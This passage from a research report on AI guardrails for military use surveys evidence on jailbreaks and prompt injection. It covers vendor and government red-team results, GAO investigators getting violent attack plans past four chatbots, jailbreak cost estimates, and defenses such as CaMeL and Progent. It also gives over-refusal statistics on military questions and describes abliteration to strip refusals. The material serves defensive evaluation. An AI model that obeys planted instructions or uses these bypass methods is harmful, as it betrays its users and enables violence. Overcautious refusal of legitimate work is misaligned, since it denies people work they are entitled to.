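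Attackers spent about 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. By the rule of three, that is compatible with a true rate of up to about one per 580 hours of similar work, which a team of fifteen could do in a week. Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage filter, with a lot of effort and some automated tools, so the zero for that filter also calls for caution.

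Some users would also be refused far more often than the average of one query in 2,000. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters' false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions, and that the linear probe, tested alone, flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate filters did. A unit that trains soldiers to survive a chemical attack would therefore see far more refusals than an accounts office. The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, though it is not clear which guardrail did so.

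### Google and OpenAI on prompt injection

Constitutional Classifiers screen for dangerous subject matter, so they offer little protection against an email containing instructions for an agent to forward the user's files. Google and OpenAI have both published accounts of how they attack their own models with such instructions.

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, describe tests at Google DeepMind in which a user asks Gemini for something ordinary, such as a summary of unread email, and a planted message tries to make it send private data to the attacker. The attacker knows neither the data nor exactly what the user has asked. The ideal planted text is therefore the one that works best on average:

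$$x_{\text{adv}}^* = \arg\max_{x_{\text{adv}}} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\mathcal{A}\big(M(x_{\text{user}}, d_{\text{priv}}, x_{\text{adv}}),\, d_{\text{priv}}\big)\right]$$

Here $M$ is the model, $x_{\text{user}}$ the user's request, $d_{\text{priv}}$ the private data and $x_{\text{adv}}$ the planted text. $\mathcal{A}$ is 1 if the model sends out the data and 0 if it doesn't, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible requests and data. The attacker can't access real users' data, so they practice on invented examples.

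This task is harder than the one in Nasr and colleagues' work, where the search attack could tune its text to each test case. It represents a mass mailing to thousands of offices well, but it represents less well a spy who has studied one office for months and knows what its staff ask for every Monday.

Shi and colleagues found that many guardrails that did well on a fixed set of attacks failed after small changes to those attacks. Models that followed instructions better were sometimes easier to hijack, presumably because they also followed the attacker's instructions better. Training on attacks made Gemini harder to hijack without noticeably hurting its other work, contrary to what much academic research had suggested. But the researchers cite an academic consensus that training cannot fully solve the problem, and they recommend defenses at every layer, down to the hardware.

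Google used what it had learned to train Gemini 2.5. A few months later, the search attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro in every test case when the model had no added guardrail. So the training did not stop a strong attack, though it may have stopped weaker ones. In Google's later tests of Gemini 4 Argon, a much stronger attacker succeeded in 34% of scenarios, which suggests that the approach has since improved.

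Shi and colleagues attacked the model directly, without the extra guardrails that would make Google's products more secure than the model alone.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model trained by reinforcement learning to attack the agent in Atlas, a browser in which ChatGPT can click, type and visit pages for the user. Before it settles on an attack, the attacker model can send drafts to a simulator, which returns the agent's full reasoning and actions. This gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over outsiders, who do not see the agent's full reasoning.

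The attacker found ways to lead the agent through tens or hundreds of harmful steps, and some of its strategies were new to OpenAI's human red-teamers. In one demonstration, the user asked for an out-of-office reply, but the agent came across a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent on such attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent the update to all Atlas users.

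The post includes no attack success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how much the update helped. OpenAI compares prompt injection to online scams and says it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". It advises users to keep the agent logged out of accounts it does not need and to give it narrow tasks. This advice is sensible, but it shifts some of the work to users.

### What the British and American institutes found

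The UK AI Security Institute tests leading models, often with the developers' help. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers two years of work on more than 30 systems. By then, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested, and the jailbroken models answered almost as accurately as similar models without safeguards.

However, the institute compares two leading systems released six months apart and finds a large difference in the time needed. An expert broke the earlier one's safeguards against biological misuse in 10 minutes, using a weakness that was already public. The later one took more than 7 hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects a novice would need far longer. The two systems are unnamed and may come from different companies, so the comparison is better evidence of what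 good safeguards can achieve than of an industry-wide trend.

Progress was also uneven within a single product. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, reports that jailbreaking took 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. One would expect this gap if the filters were trained on only a few subjects. Open models took about a fifteenth of the effort, since anyone with a copy can switch off the filters and easily train away the refusals.

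More capable models were not reliably harder to attack. Across models in the first Gray Swan contest, scores on a science test explained less than 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. The UK AI Security Institute notes that a more capable model can be easier to attack if it understands a language or code that the weaker model monitoring it does not. The Institute attributes the differences in resistance mainly to how much work each company put into its safeguards.

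The institute's testers had help that most attackers lack. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI gave them unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, models without guardrails, and internal policy documents, while Anthropic gave British and American government researchers access to its classifiers. An outsider with the same skill would probably have needed more than 7 hours.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department's standards agency, has focused on prompt injection, which it calls agent hijacking. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, reports tests of an agent built on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the most resistant models on AgentDojo. The best existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. CAISI and the UK institute then wrote attacks for this model, the best of which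 succeeded in 81% of cases.

This result is unusually convincing because the red-teamers developed their attacks on some of the users' tasks and measured the success rate on others, so they could not tune an attack to the test case. They wrote the attacks for a simulated office workspace, but the attacks also worked in simulated travel, banking and chat services. An attacker may therefore not need to know much about the office that receives the planted text.

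CAISI also found that success rates varied widely with the attacker's goal. Across five goals, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing files and demanding a ransom, the average success rate on a single attempt was 57%. The rate was high for running a malicious program and low for stealing a large amount of data. With 25 attempts at each, the average rose to 80%. If every attempt had the same independent 57% chance, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded, so some of the cases must have been very resistant.

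This test used simulated tools and a model that is long out of date. CAISI later helped analyze Gray Swan's contest of late 2025. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such contests can help customers choose between models, because the success rates differed so sharply.

### GAO's tests of four public services

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, tested whole products under conditions close to real use. For *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026), GAO investigators posed as ordinary users of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most-used AI services as of April 2026. They asked two of the services for help with a bomb meant to kill many people and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. ABC News reported the findings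 on November 18 in *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

All four services produced plans, each in under 12 hours, that GAO judged viable after research, surveillance and interviews with experts. Every service's safeguards reacted by refusing, deleting information or suspending an account, but the investigators got around them each time with common techniques. Officials from the four companies generally said they would keep improving their products' safety.

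GAO's results are the best evidence that jailbreaks work on products as sold, with their layers of guardrails in place. They cannot be used to compare vendors, because GAO labels the services A to D without identifying them. They cover the versions running in spring 2026, and vendors replace their models every few months. GAO checked whether the information would work, but this doesn't show how much of it a person could have found with a search engine. Twelve hours is also too short for much patching.

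GAO's results do not contradict Anthropic's, because the tests differed in subject and difficulty. Anthropic's classifiers cover CBRN weapons, while GAO asked about conventional explosives, drones and firearms. GAO also needed only one usable plan from each service, which is easier to get than a universal jailbreak. Together, the tests suggest that a vendor can defend a few subjects well while leaving many others weakly defended.

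### The price of a jailbreak

If skilled attackers nearly always succeed eventually, recording only whether they succeeded does little to show which product is safer. One alternative is to measure how much an attack costs. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, did this in July 2026 for *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026). It broke known jailbreaks into components, had a program recombine them, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four leading models. It then estimated how much an attacker with the same program would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field.

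| Model | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $58 for all fields tested, $24 for cyberattacks alone |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None found; over $14,000 if one exists |
| Claude Fable 5 | None found; over $14,000 if one exists |

FAR.AI had previously red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers, but it attacked all four models under the same conditions. The spread of more than a hundredfold is far too large to be due to chance. Cisco, which sells AI security products, also found wide differences when it tested 15 models on questions about biological weapons. Attack success rates ranged from 8% to 88%, The Next Web reports.

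A price is in some ways a better measure than an attack success rate. A buyer can compare it with what a likely opponent can afford, whereas a success rate of zero can be mistaken for proof of security. But the price depends on the attacker's tools. FAR.AI's figures are for an attacker who makes little effort, and for some models an expert found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks. The price can also collapse once somebody publishes a jailbreak, because others can then use it for almost nothing until the vendor patches it. The UK institute used a published jailbreak to break one system in 10 minutes.

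These results suggest that skilled people with time to spare can break nearly every guardrail. The exceptions are the final version of Anthropic's classifiers and FAR.AI's two strongest models, in which testers found no universal jailbreak within a limited budget. Some products are now hard enough to break that it makes a practical difference, but only on certain subjects and against certain attackers.

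The need for seven hours of expert work will deter most people who act on impulse, and a price of $14,000 will deter many criminals, but neither would deter an intelligence service. These obstacles are more useful when the vendor can see the attempts, because a search that takes hundreds of thousands of prompts gives the vendor many chances to notice, ban the account and fix the weakness. This helps less against prompt injection, because an attacker can practice on an ordinary account with harmless goals, or on a copy of an open model, and the target may see only a single email.

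How hard a model is to jailbreak also matters less if the attacker can switch to another product. A would-be bomb-maker who fails with one chatbot can try the next, so the public's safety depends largely on the weakest one. But a spy who wants files from a particular office has to hijack the model that office uses, so its own model's resistance to injection matters more to a military buyer than the resistance of the market as a whole.

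Most of the figures above are about jailbreaks, however, and nobody has published a comparable price list for hijacking agents.

### What these tests leave open about government versions

A government version may lack the guardrails that did well in the test. Claude Gov, for instance, had only a monitor that could not block anything, so the record of the Constitutional Classifiers provides almost no evidence about it. A department can also add its own filters, which the vendor's tests would not cover.

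Bans and rapid patches depend on monitoring traffic. Anthropic does this for its commercial service but could not do it for Claude Gov. On a military network, DOD would have to watch for repeated attacks itself or allow the vendor to. Fixes from OpenAI's fast cycle of attack and repair would also reach DOD late if a retrained model needed months of security testing, as ChatGPT Mil did before its approval. However, strangers cannot open accounts on a closed network, which prevents many of the attempted attacks that a public service faces.

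In the tests by GAO and FAR.AI, the user was the attacker. The tests help in assessing the risk from a dishonest insider, but they did not measure whether instructions hidden in a supplier's invoice could hijack an assistant. FAR.AI's results should still interest DOD, because Gemini and Grok, the two brands whose guardrails FAR.AI broke for under $300, are two of the three on GenAI.mil. It is unknown whether the government versions are equally weak, since they may run on different models or behind different filters.

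Vendors' own prompt injection tests come closer to the danger an office faces, but the systems they tested differ from the government versions. OpenAI attacked an agent that browses the web, whereas planted text would be more likely to reach ChatGPT Mil in an uploaded document. Google tested Gemini without the product's other guardrails. Either difference could make the government version safer or less safe than the published results suggest.

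The UK institute does not name the systems in its report, so a buyer cannot look up a particular product. The findings cover only models released by October 2025.

Some military users may switch models. Sabin reports in *Future of Cybersecurity*, an Axios newsletter, that US Cyber Command is building infrastructure to swap models regardless of vendor or country of origin, in case its operators want, for example, an open model made in China. CAISI has found that agents running on models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, are easier to hijack than agents running on leading American models, including to make them run malware and give away passwords. A command that makes such a swap would need test results for the new model before relying on it.

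## Designs that limit what a hijacked model can do

Most of the guardrails that adaptive attacks have broken rely on a model's judgment, either the main model's or a filter's. A **system-level defense** is built on the assumption that someone will eventually fool the model. Ordinary software outside the model limits which data it can use and which actions it can take, and those limits hold whatever text the model reads.

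Web developers had a similar problem when attackers typed database commands into web forms, and sites that pasted the form's text into a query ran the commands. Developers solved this by setting the structure of the query before inserting the visitor's text, so that the text could no longer act as a command. Better recognition of malicious text did not solve it, as Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*. Setting the structure first can't work inside a language model, because ordinary language has no grammar that separates instructions from data, so the separation has to happen outside the model.

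### CaMeL: a fixed plan and labeled data

Suppose the imagined travel office lets its assistant read and send email. A clerk asks it to answer the Harbor Hotel's latest message, using the clerk's notes on the trip. The notes also list discounts other hotels have offered. The Harbor Hotel has hidden two instructions in its message, one to forward the office's inbox to an outside address and the other to quote the rival discounts in the reply.

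Google DeepMind's CaMeL divides this job between two models and an interpreter, which is ordinary software that runs a program line by line. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes the process, which would handle the clerk's request as follows.

1. A "privileged" model reads the request and nothing else. It writes a plan as a short program: fetch the hotel's latest message, fetch the notes, get a draft reply, send the draft to the hotel's known address.
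2. The interpreter runs the plan and makes the tool calls. The privileged model never sees what they return, so hidden text cannot persuade it to add a step.
3. To get the draft, the interpreter gives the message and the notes to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. Its answer becomes a value in the plan.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL's developers call these labels capabilities.
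5. Before each tool call, a policy that someone has written in advance checks the labels and allows or denies the call.

The instruction to forward the inbox fails because the plan has no such step. The other instruction can still trick the quarantined model into copying the discounts into the draft. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) works through a very similar case, in which the two-model split alone does not stop the private notes from going out in the reply. Labels can prevent this leak. The notes are labeled private, so any answer the quarantined model bases on them is also labeled private, and a policy against sending private values to outsiders blocks the reply.

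However, the label depends on the draft's sources, not its content. An honest draft that took only the arrival time from the notes would carry the same label, so the policy would also stop it unless the clerk approved it. Labels also protect the other parts of a tool call. In a worked example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model takes a recipient's address from an untrusted email. The address stays marked as untrusted, so a policy can refuse to send anything there.

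CaMeLoT, two of whose developers work at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, extends CaMeL by checking the whole plan before any step runs. If a security team requires approval before an agent cuts a computer off from the network, CaMeL alone would catch a missing approval only at the last step, after the agent had done all the other work.

### Progent: rules on tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks each tool call against a list of rules. Each rule names a tool and sets conditions on its arguments, and the software blocks any call that no rule allows. For the clerk's request, a language model would write rules that let the agent read the hotel's messages, open the trip notes, and send email only to the hotel's address.

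Forwarding the inbox also fails here, because the outside address matches no rule. But a reply containing the rival discounts goes to a permitted address, so a rule that does not restrict the body of the email would let it through. Narisetty and colleagues note that Progent does not track where the data in a tool call came from. *ToolFence* (2026) uses the term "within-tool hijacking" for attacks that keep a permitted tool and change what goes into it.

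An agent often finds out midway that it needs more permissions. The hotel's message might ask for the answer at a new address, and the model that writes the rules may then propose adding it. Let $A(P)$ be the set of tool calls that the rules $P$ allow. New rules $P'$ take effect automatically only if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P)$$

which means that they allow nothing the old rules did not. A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind, makes the comparison. Any wider set of rules needs approval, so an attacker who fools the rule-writing model cannot quietly gain permissions. A clerk who approves the new address without looking can still give them away.

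Both systems did well in their developers' tests. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the success of AgentDojo's fixed attack from 39.9% of test cases to 1.0%. Only 6% of rule updates needed approval, and in the main test the researchers approved them all automatically to imitate a careless user. Their own adaptive attacks, some aimed at the rule-writing model, raised the rate only slightly. For CaMeL, Narisetty and colleagues cite results in which the agent completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks with the system and 84% without it, and no injections of the kind CaMeL is meant to stop succeeded. The agent used nearly three times as many tokens with CaMeL as without it.

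### AutoDojo

In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the same adaptive attack against ten guardrails, including CaMeL and Progent. The attack is a search like the one Nasr and colleagues used, but with only six rounds per attack goal. The attacker learns only how often each injection worked and doesn't know which guardrail it faces. As in Google's 2025 tests of Gemini, the same injected text has to work on several user requests.

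The table shows selected results with GPT-4o-mini as the agent. "Tasks completed" is the share of ordinary tasks the agent finished with no attack present, and the attack columns give shares of 389 test cases.

| Guardrail | Type | Tasks completed | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 67% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 44% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI detector | Filter | 47% | 7.2% | 15.4% |
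| DataFilter | Filter | 65% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | System-level, with a model as judge | 49% | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| Progent | System-level | 63% | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| ROPE | System-level | 60% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| CaMeL | System-level | 26% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Ma and colleagues highlight five guardrails that had kept the fixed attack's success rate very low on this model. AutoDojo raised that rate again for all of them except Progent. CaMeL and ROPE, which were not among the five, also withstood AutoDojo. ROPE blocks a tool call if a sensitive part of it, such as a payee, comes from untrusted text. Some of AutoDojo's developers also built ROPE, but this is less of a concern because they also helped to build DRIFT and PIGuard, which did worse.

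On the other four models, the adaptive attack succeeded against Progent in 0.5% to 4.6% of cases. On three of those models, it succeeded slightly more often than the fixed attack. The success rate against CaMeL did not exceed 1.8% on any model.

The effectiveness of filters depended heavily on how the user worded the request. When the request left the choice of action to outside text, as in "do everything on the to-do list at this address", the adaptive attack got past PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini in 54% of cases. When the request spelled everything out, the rate was 17%. With Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, the rate stayed at or below 11% for every kind of request. This is partly because Progent and DRIFT often grant only read-only tools for vague requests, which stops the attacker but may also keep the model from completing the user's task.

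This attacker was much weaker than the swarm of agents that Google DeepMind used on Gemini. To save money, Ma and colleagues also developed their attacks on Progent with a cheaper rule-writing model than the one in the final test. They describe the resulting rates as a lower bound. A stronger attacker might well do better against Progent, whose rule-writing model reads untrusted text when it updates the rules.

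CaMeL's security depends less on tests of how often attacks succeed. The privileged model never reads the hidden text, so however persuasive that text is, it cannot change the list of steps unless the software has a bug. A buyer can therefore work out in advance the worst that a completely hijacked model could do, which is a more definite basis for a contract than an attack success rate.

### Two smaller tests by security companies

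In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, a company that builds its own security tools on this kind of defense, reported a test of Progent. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, acted as the agent and also wrote the rules. The researchers' adaptive attack tried to get the rule-writing model to allow a harmful action by presenting it as a routine step someone had already authorized. Averaged over three simulated workplaces and three runs, attacks succeeded in 25.8% of test cases without Progent. With Progent, the fixed attack succeeded in 4.2% and the adaptive attack in 2.6%.

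An adaptive attack that does worse than a fixed one is probably a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues suspect that their polite wording made the agent itself less likely to obey. They call their result consistent with Progent being a harder target, but not proof of it. In one of the three workplaces, no attack succeeded even without Progent, so it contributed nothing to the comparison. Leaving it out raises the averages to about 39%, 6% and 4%. The three runs used identical settings, so their close agreement is little evidence of how other attacks would fare. On this small model, Progent also cut the share of tasks completed under attack from 45% to 27% and required about 15 times as many model calls per task.

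*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, an April 2026 study, tested whether an attacker posing as a user could extract three secrets, such as a login token, from a model's standing instructions. Only a check in application code, which blocked any reply containing text copied from those instructions, kept every secret. The task was narrow, and the study came from Swept AI, a company that sells AI security testing, with a co-author at the University of Michigan.

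The researchers also scored leaks by looking for exact copies of the same text. If the model had spelled a secret backward or put it in code, the filter would have missed it and the scoring would have recorded no leak. The travel office's reply scanner, which looked only for digits, had the same weakness. So the zero in 15,000 attacks shows that the filter reliably catches exact copies, but it does not show that no secret got out. (The attack count is itself uncertain, because the paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would make 30,000.)

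The study also tested all the other guardrails together, without the filter. Of 5,000 attacks, 23 leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where each secret counts for 0.30, so by the study's own scoring this combination also kept all three secrets. Guardrails without an output filter did much worse on their own, each failing within 277 rounds of ten attacks. Perhaps Swept AI's most useful advice is to keep secrets out of the prompt altogether, because a model can't reveal a password it has never seen.

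### Lost tasks and the work of writing rules

A fixed plan suits a request whose steps are clear from the start, but it suits "do what this email asks" badly because the steps are in the untrusted text. *AgentDyn* (2026) introduced a benchmark with many open-ended tasks of this kind, and found that guardrails reduced task completion far more there than on AgentDojo. In *Evolution Under Fire*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDyn with two models. None of the 560 attacks succeeded, but the agent also completed none of the 60 ordinary tasks. A system that does nothing is perfectly secure, so the zero attack success rate is worthless to a buyer. The agent's failure to complete tasks may partly reflect missing policies, because CaMeL needs extensive ones for each new workplace. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own tests on AgentDyn for this reason.

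In the same experiments, GPT-4o-mini completed three tasks with Progent and an open Qwen model completed four. Progent reduced successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 282 to 66 out of 560, but with Qwen they rose from 180 to 510. Blocking tool calls seems unlikely to nearly triple the number of successful attacks, so the scoring may be at fault. Shi, He and colleagues found that one AgentDojo task counts an attack as successful even when Progent has blocked the call. Whatever the cause, a buyer should not assume that results on one model carry over to another.

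A protected agent may not have to complete fewer tasks. Wang and colleagues had a program repeatedly rewrite the software around the agent and keep the versions that stayed useful. The version they selected completed 28 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, one more than the unprotected agent, and let through 17 attacks. They developed it on this benchmark, though, so it may do worse elsewhere.

Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to protect, because they normally look at the screen before each click, and a planner that must never see untrusted content can't do that. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write branches in advance for what might appear. Their agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could also steer it without changing the plan. For example, if the plan included closing any cookie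 notice, a fake notice inside an advertisement could get the agent to click through to the attacker's site.

Rules about which tools an agent may use also depend on the agent having separate tools for different actions. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that do everything, from reading files to contacting other computers, by typing commands into a terminal. When the terminal is the only tool, a rule cannot allow reading files and forbid contacting other computers unless it distinguishes harmless commands from harmful ones.

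Someone also has to write the rules and decide what counts as trusted. People who know the workplace write CaMeL's policies, while a model writes most of Progent's and people approve the exceptions. Users who are asked for approval often get used to clicking "yes". Both systems also trust the user's own request. If the clerk pastes the hotel's message into the chat instead of letting the assistant fetch it, the hidden instructions become part of the trusted request.

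### Harm within the rules

The simplest attack on the travel office was a hidden line asking the assistant to recommend one hotel first. No rule on tool calls would stop it, because recommending a hotel is the assistant's job. Shi, He and colleagues put such attacks outside Progent's scope and removed two of them from their AgentDojo tests. They argued that an attacker who controls the information could falsify it, which would fool a person too. In AutoDojo's tests, the few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL were all in the travel service, possibly because that is where AgentDojo's attacks of this kind are found.

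CaMeL is also not designed to prevent slanted summaries. Its developers explicitly did not try to stop attacks that only affect the text a person reads. A system-level defense can restrict very little in an assistant that only summarizes uploaded documents, and much of the document work planned for ChatGPT Mil seems to be of this type.

Private data can also escape without appearing in any message. Suppose the clerk's plan is to ask the Harbor Hotel for a better price only if a rival in the notes is cheaper. The request contains nothing from the notes, but the hotel learns from it that a rival is cheaper. Labels that track data but not a plan's choices miss this kind of leak, and CaMeL's developers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents and defenses against them, adds that steps that are each permitted alone can do harm in combination.

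These designs also do little about jailbreaks. CaMeL and Progent treat the user's request as legitimate, so a user who wants forbidden text gets a plan for producing it. Progent lets an organization set fixed rules that no user's request can override, so it could stop a dishonest clerk from emailing files to outsiders. But it cannot control what the model writes in the clerk's chat window, where refusals and filters remain the main protection.

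## Evidence from military settings

Little public evidence shows how guardrails hold up in military use. Tucker reported that DOD put ChatGPT Mil through months of security testing, but the length of the testing doesn't indicate its results. When the Department of War announced GenAI.mil, it called the platform's tools "secure for operational use" based on their certification for Impact Level 5 and for controlled unclassified information. Those certifications concern hosting data safely, so they are weak evidence about whether the tools resist jailbreaks and prompt injections.

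Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, doubts that the testing is rigorous enough, noting that DOD had recently halved its Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Khlaaf also argued from public evaluation results that the four commercial models DOD was then buying would probably fall short of the usual defense thresholds for critical uses.

The military studies described below mostly concern bias, refusals and knowledge of the rules of war. They don't measure how often an attacker succeeds, so for now readers have to infer that from the civilian studies.

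### DOD's crowdsourced exercises

DOD's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office runs a program called Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming. On January 2, 2025, DOD announced the results of a pilot in military medicine, in *CDAO Sponsors Crowdsourced AI Assurance Pilot in the Context of Military Medicine*. More than 200 people, including clinicians and health-care analysts from the armed forces, tested three popular language models for two possible uses, summarizing clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. They produced over 800 findings of potential vulnerabilities and biases. Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that specializes in evaluating AI, conducted the pilot with the Defense Health Agency.

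A DOD spokesperson gave more details to DefenseScoop for *Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’*. The participants were volunteers and worked with fictional cases. The organizers hid the models' identities, and DOD did not reveal them afterward. Some findings concerned demographic bias, but the spokesperson shared little else about them.

The 800 findings do not give an attack success rate, because DOD did not report the number of attempts. If 200 participants had sent 20 prompts each, there would have been one finding for every five prompts. If they had sent 200 each, there would have been one for every 50. The total also combines attacks with other kinds of problem, such as a chatbot recommending different treatment for two patients who differ only in ethnicity, which is a serious fault but not the result of an attack.

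The exercise was closer to a trial by future users than to an attack. Clinicians are well placed to notice a wrong dose or a missing allergy, but few have practice getting past guardrails. DOD asked them to simulate real situations, such as summarizing a record or seeking clinical advice. DOD's description of the exercise doesn't mention instructions hidden in a record for the model to read, although patients and other hospitals write some of the text in medical files. It also doesn't mention attacks adapted to a particular guardrail, or tools that a hijacked model could have misused.

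DOD planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for evaluating future vendors. Such datasets should work reasonably well for bias, since no opponent is looking for new ways to make a model biased. As security tests, they would have the same weaknesses as other static tests. The office was also writing a playbook to help other parts of DOD run their own exercises, which could include adaptive attacks.

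In an earlier, narrower exercise from January 29 to February 27, 2024, the same office offered $24,000 in prizes for finding bias in an open-source chatbot, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s new bug bounty seeks to find bias in AI systems* (2024). Only bias for or against legally protected groups counted.

The winner, who blogs as securingdev, described the contest in *Hacking AI Bias while Hacking Human Bias*. The first 35 people to submit five valid findings went on to a prize round. securingdev submitted 150 findings in all, and complained that the reviewers were inconsistent and dismissed some answers just because they contained words such as "may" or "likely". In one test the model began to refuse a request and then got stuck repeating a single word. The reviewers marked this "Not Applicable" because it wasn't bias. They were following the rules, but a contest with these rules can't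 measure how often guardrails fail.

### Other military research

SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), a program at DOD's advanced research agency, DARPA, resembles the adaptive re-tests more closely, though its targets are autonomous vehicles and not language models. In DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), program manager Nathaniel Bastian says that nobody has a well-developed way to check AI systems already in the field for vulnerabilities. Most demonstrations of attacks on AI have taken place in laboratories, where researchers control the data and can see inside the model, so the attacks may work less well in real operations. The program's web page, *SABER*, concludes that the operational security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

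SABER is meant to build a red team that will attack ground and air vehicles in realistic exercises, improving its methods over time. According to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the organizers will vary how much information the red team gets about the system under test, to see how much difference access makes. Varying access would be worth copying in tests of language models, since knowing how MELON worked helped the attacker in Nasr and colleagues' study get past it. DARPA accepted SABER proposals until May 2025 and planned 24 months of work, so the program will run until at least mid-2027.

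Army Futures Command developed MilBench to measure how much a language model knows about Army subjects. MilBench does not test whether the model respects safety constraints, as Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) note in *ARMOR 2025*.

*Exploring Potential Prompt Injection Attacks in Federated Military LLMs and Their Mitigation* (2025) considers models that several allied forces share, and warns that a single injection could affect the whole system. This is plausible because a document that one ally trusts could reach everyone's assistant, but the warning is not a measurement of how often this happens.

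### How often models refuse military requests

Refusals are the guardrail with the most public military data. *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues, 2026) tested 31 public models and three military ones on 221 realistic questions. US Army veterans wrote the questions, which a soldier might legitimately ask but a model might consider unsafe. The table shows the results for six of the public models. A "deflected" question got only a vague reply or a change of subject, and a separate filter probably caused the blank replies.

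| Model | Answered | Refused | Deflected | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 66.7% | 25.8% | 6.2% | 1.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 33.5% | 6.5% | 12.8% |
| Grok 4 | 42.1% | 45.1% | 12.8% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.0% | 60.3% | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.2% | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 97.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

The veterans deliberately chose questions that models were likely to refuse, so GPT-5.2's 95% refusal rate can't be taken as the rate for soldiers' requests in general. FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which makes military models and would benefit if buyers lost faith in general-purpose ones. However, their scoring may undercount refusals. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't" and sent only the replies containing one to an automated judge, so an evasive reply without such a phrase would count as an answer.

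Johns and colleagues got almost the opposite result when they tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions they had written about the law of war, the rules of engagement and military ethics rules. No model refused more than 1.7% of the questions. GPT-5 Mini got about 94% of them right, but it answered only 3.5% of the veterans' questions.

The difference is probably in the questions. Johns and colleagues screened theirs to avoid violent content, and a question about what the rules permit is easier for a model to accept than a request for help with an attack. Even so, some models balked at terms such as "engage" and "hostile intent". (DeepSeek R1, the most willing of the public models in the veterans' test, refused questions in nine of the twelve categories here. This may partly be a matter of formatting, because any reply that didn't match one of the lettered options counted as a refusal.)

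Neither study estimates how often models refuse ordinary military work. An office that uses GenAI.mil for travel forms and policy memos will presumably see few refusals, and a unit planning raids would see many more. Both studies also used publicly available models, and government versions may behave differently.

DOD has at least considered asking for fewer refusals. The Intercept (2026) obtained a heavily redacted DOD document that includes a request for a version of OpenAI's technology with "minimal refusal rates". OpenAI said that the document was an early draft, that it had rejected the wording and that the final agreement doesn't contain it. The Intercept had requested only final documents, and none of the ones it received was marked as a draft.

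### What removing refusals does to other protections

FitzGerald and colleagues also tried to remove refusals from EdgeRunner 20B, a military model based on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b. They used "abliteration", which compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, finds the main difference, and edits the parameters to suppress it. This requires access to the parameters, so a customer who rents a closed model can't do it.

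The version FitzGerald and colleagues highlight answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 3.0%, and did about 2% worse on other military tasks. A version with more refusals removed answered 93% of the questions but did 14% worse on military tasks, and they consider losses of that size unacceptable.

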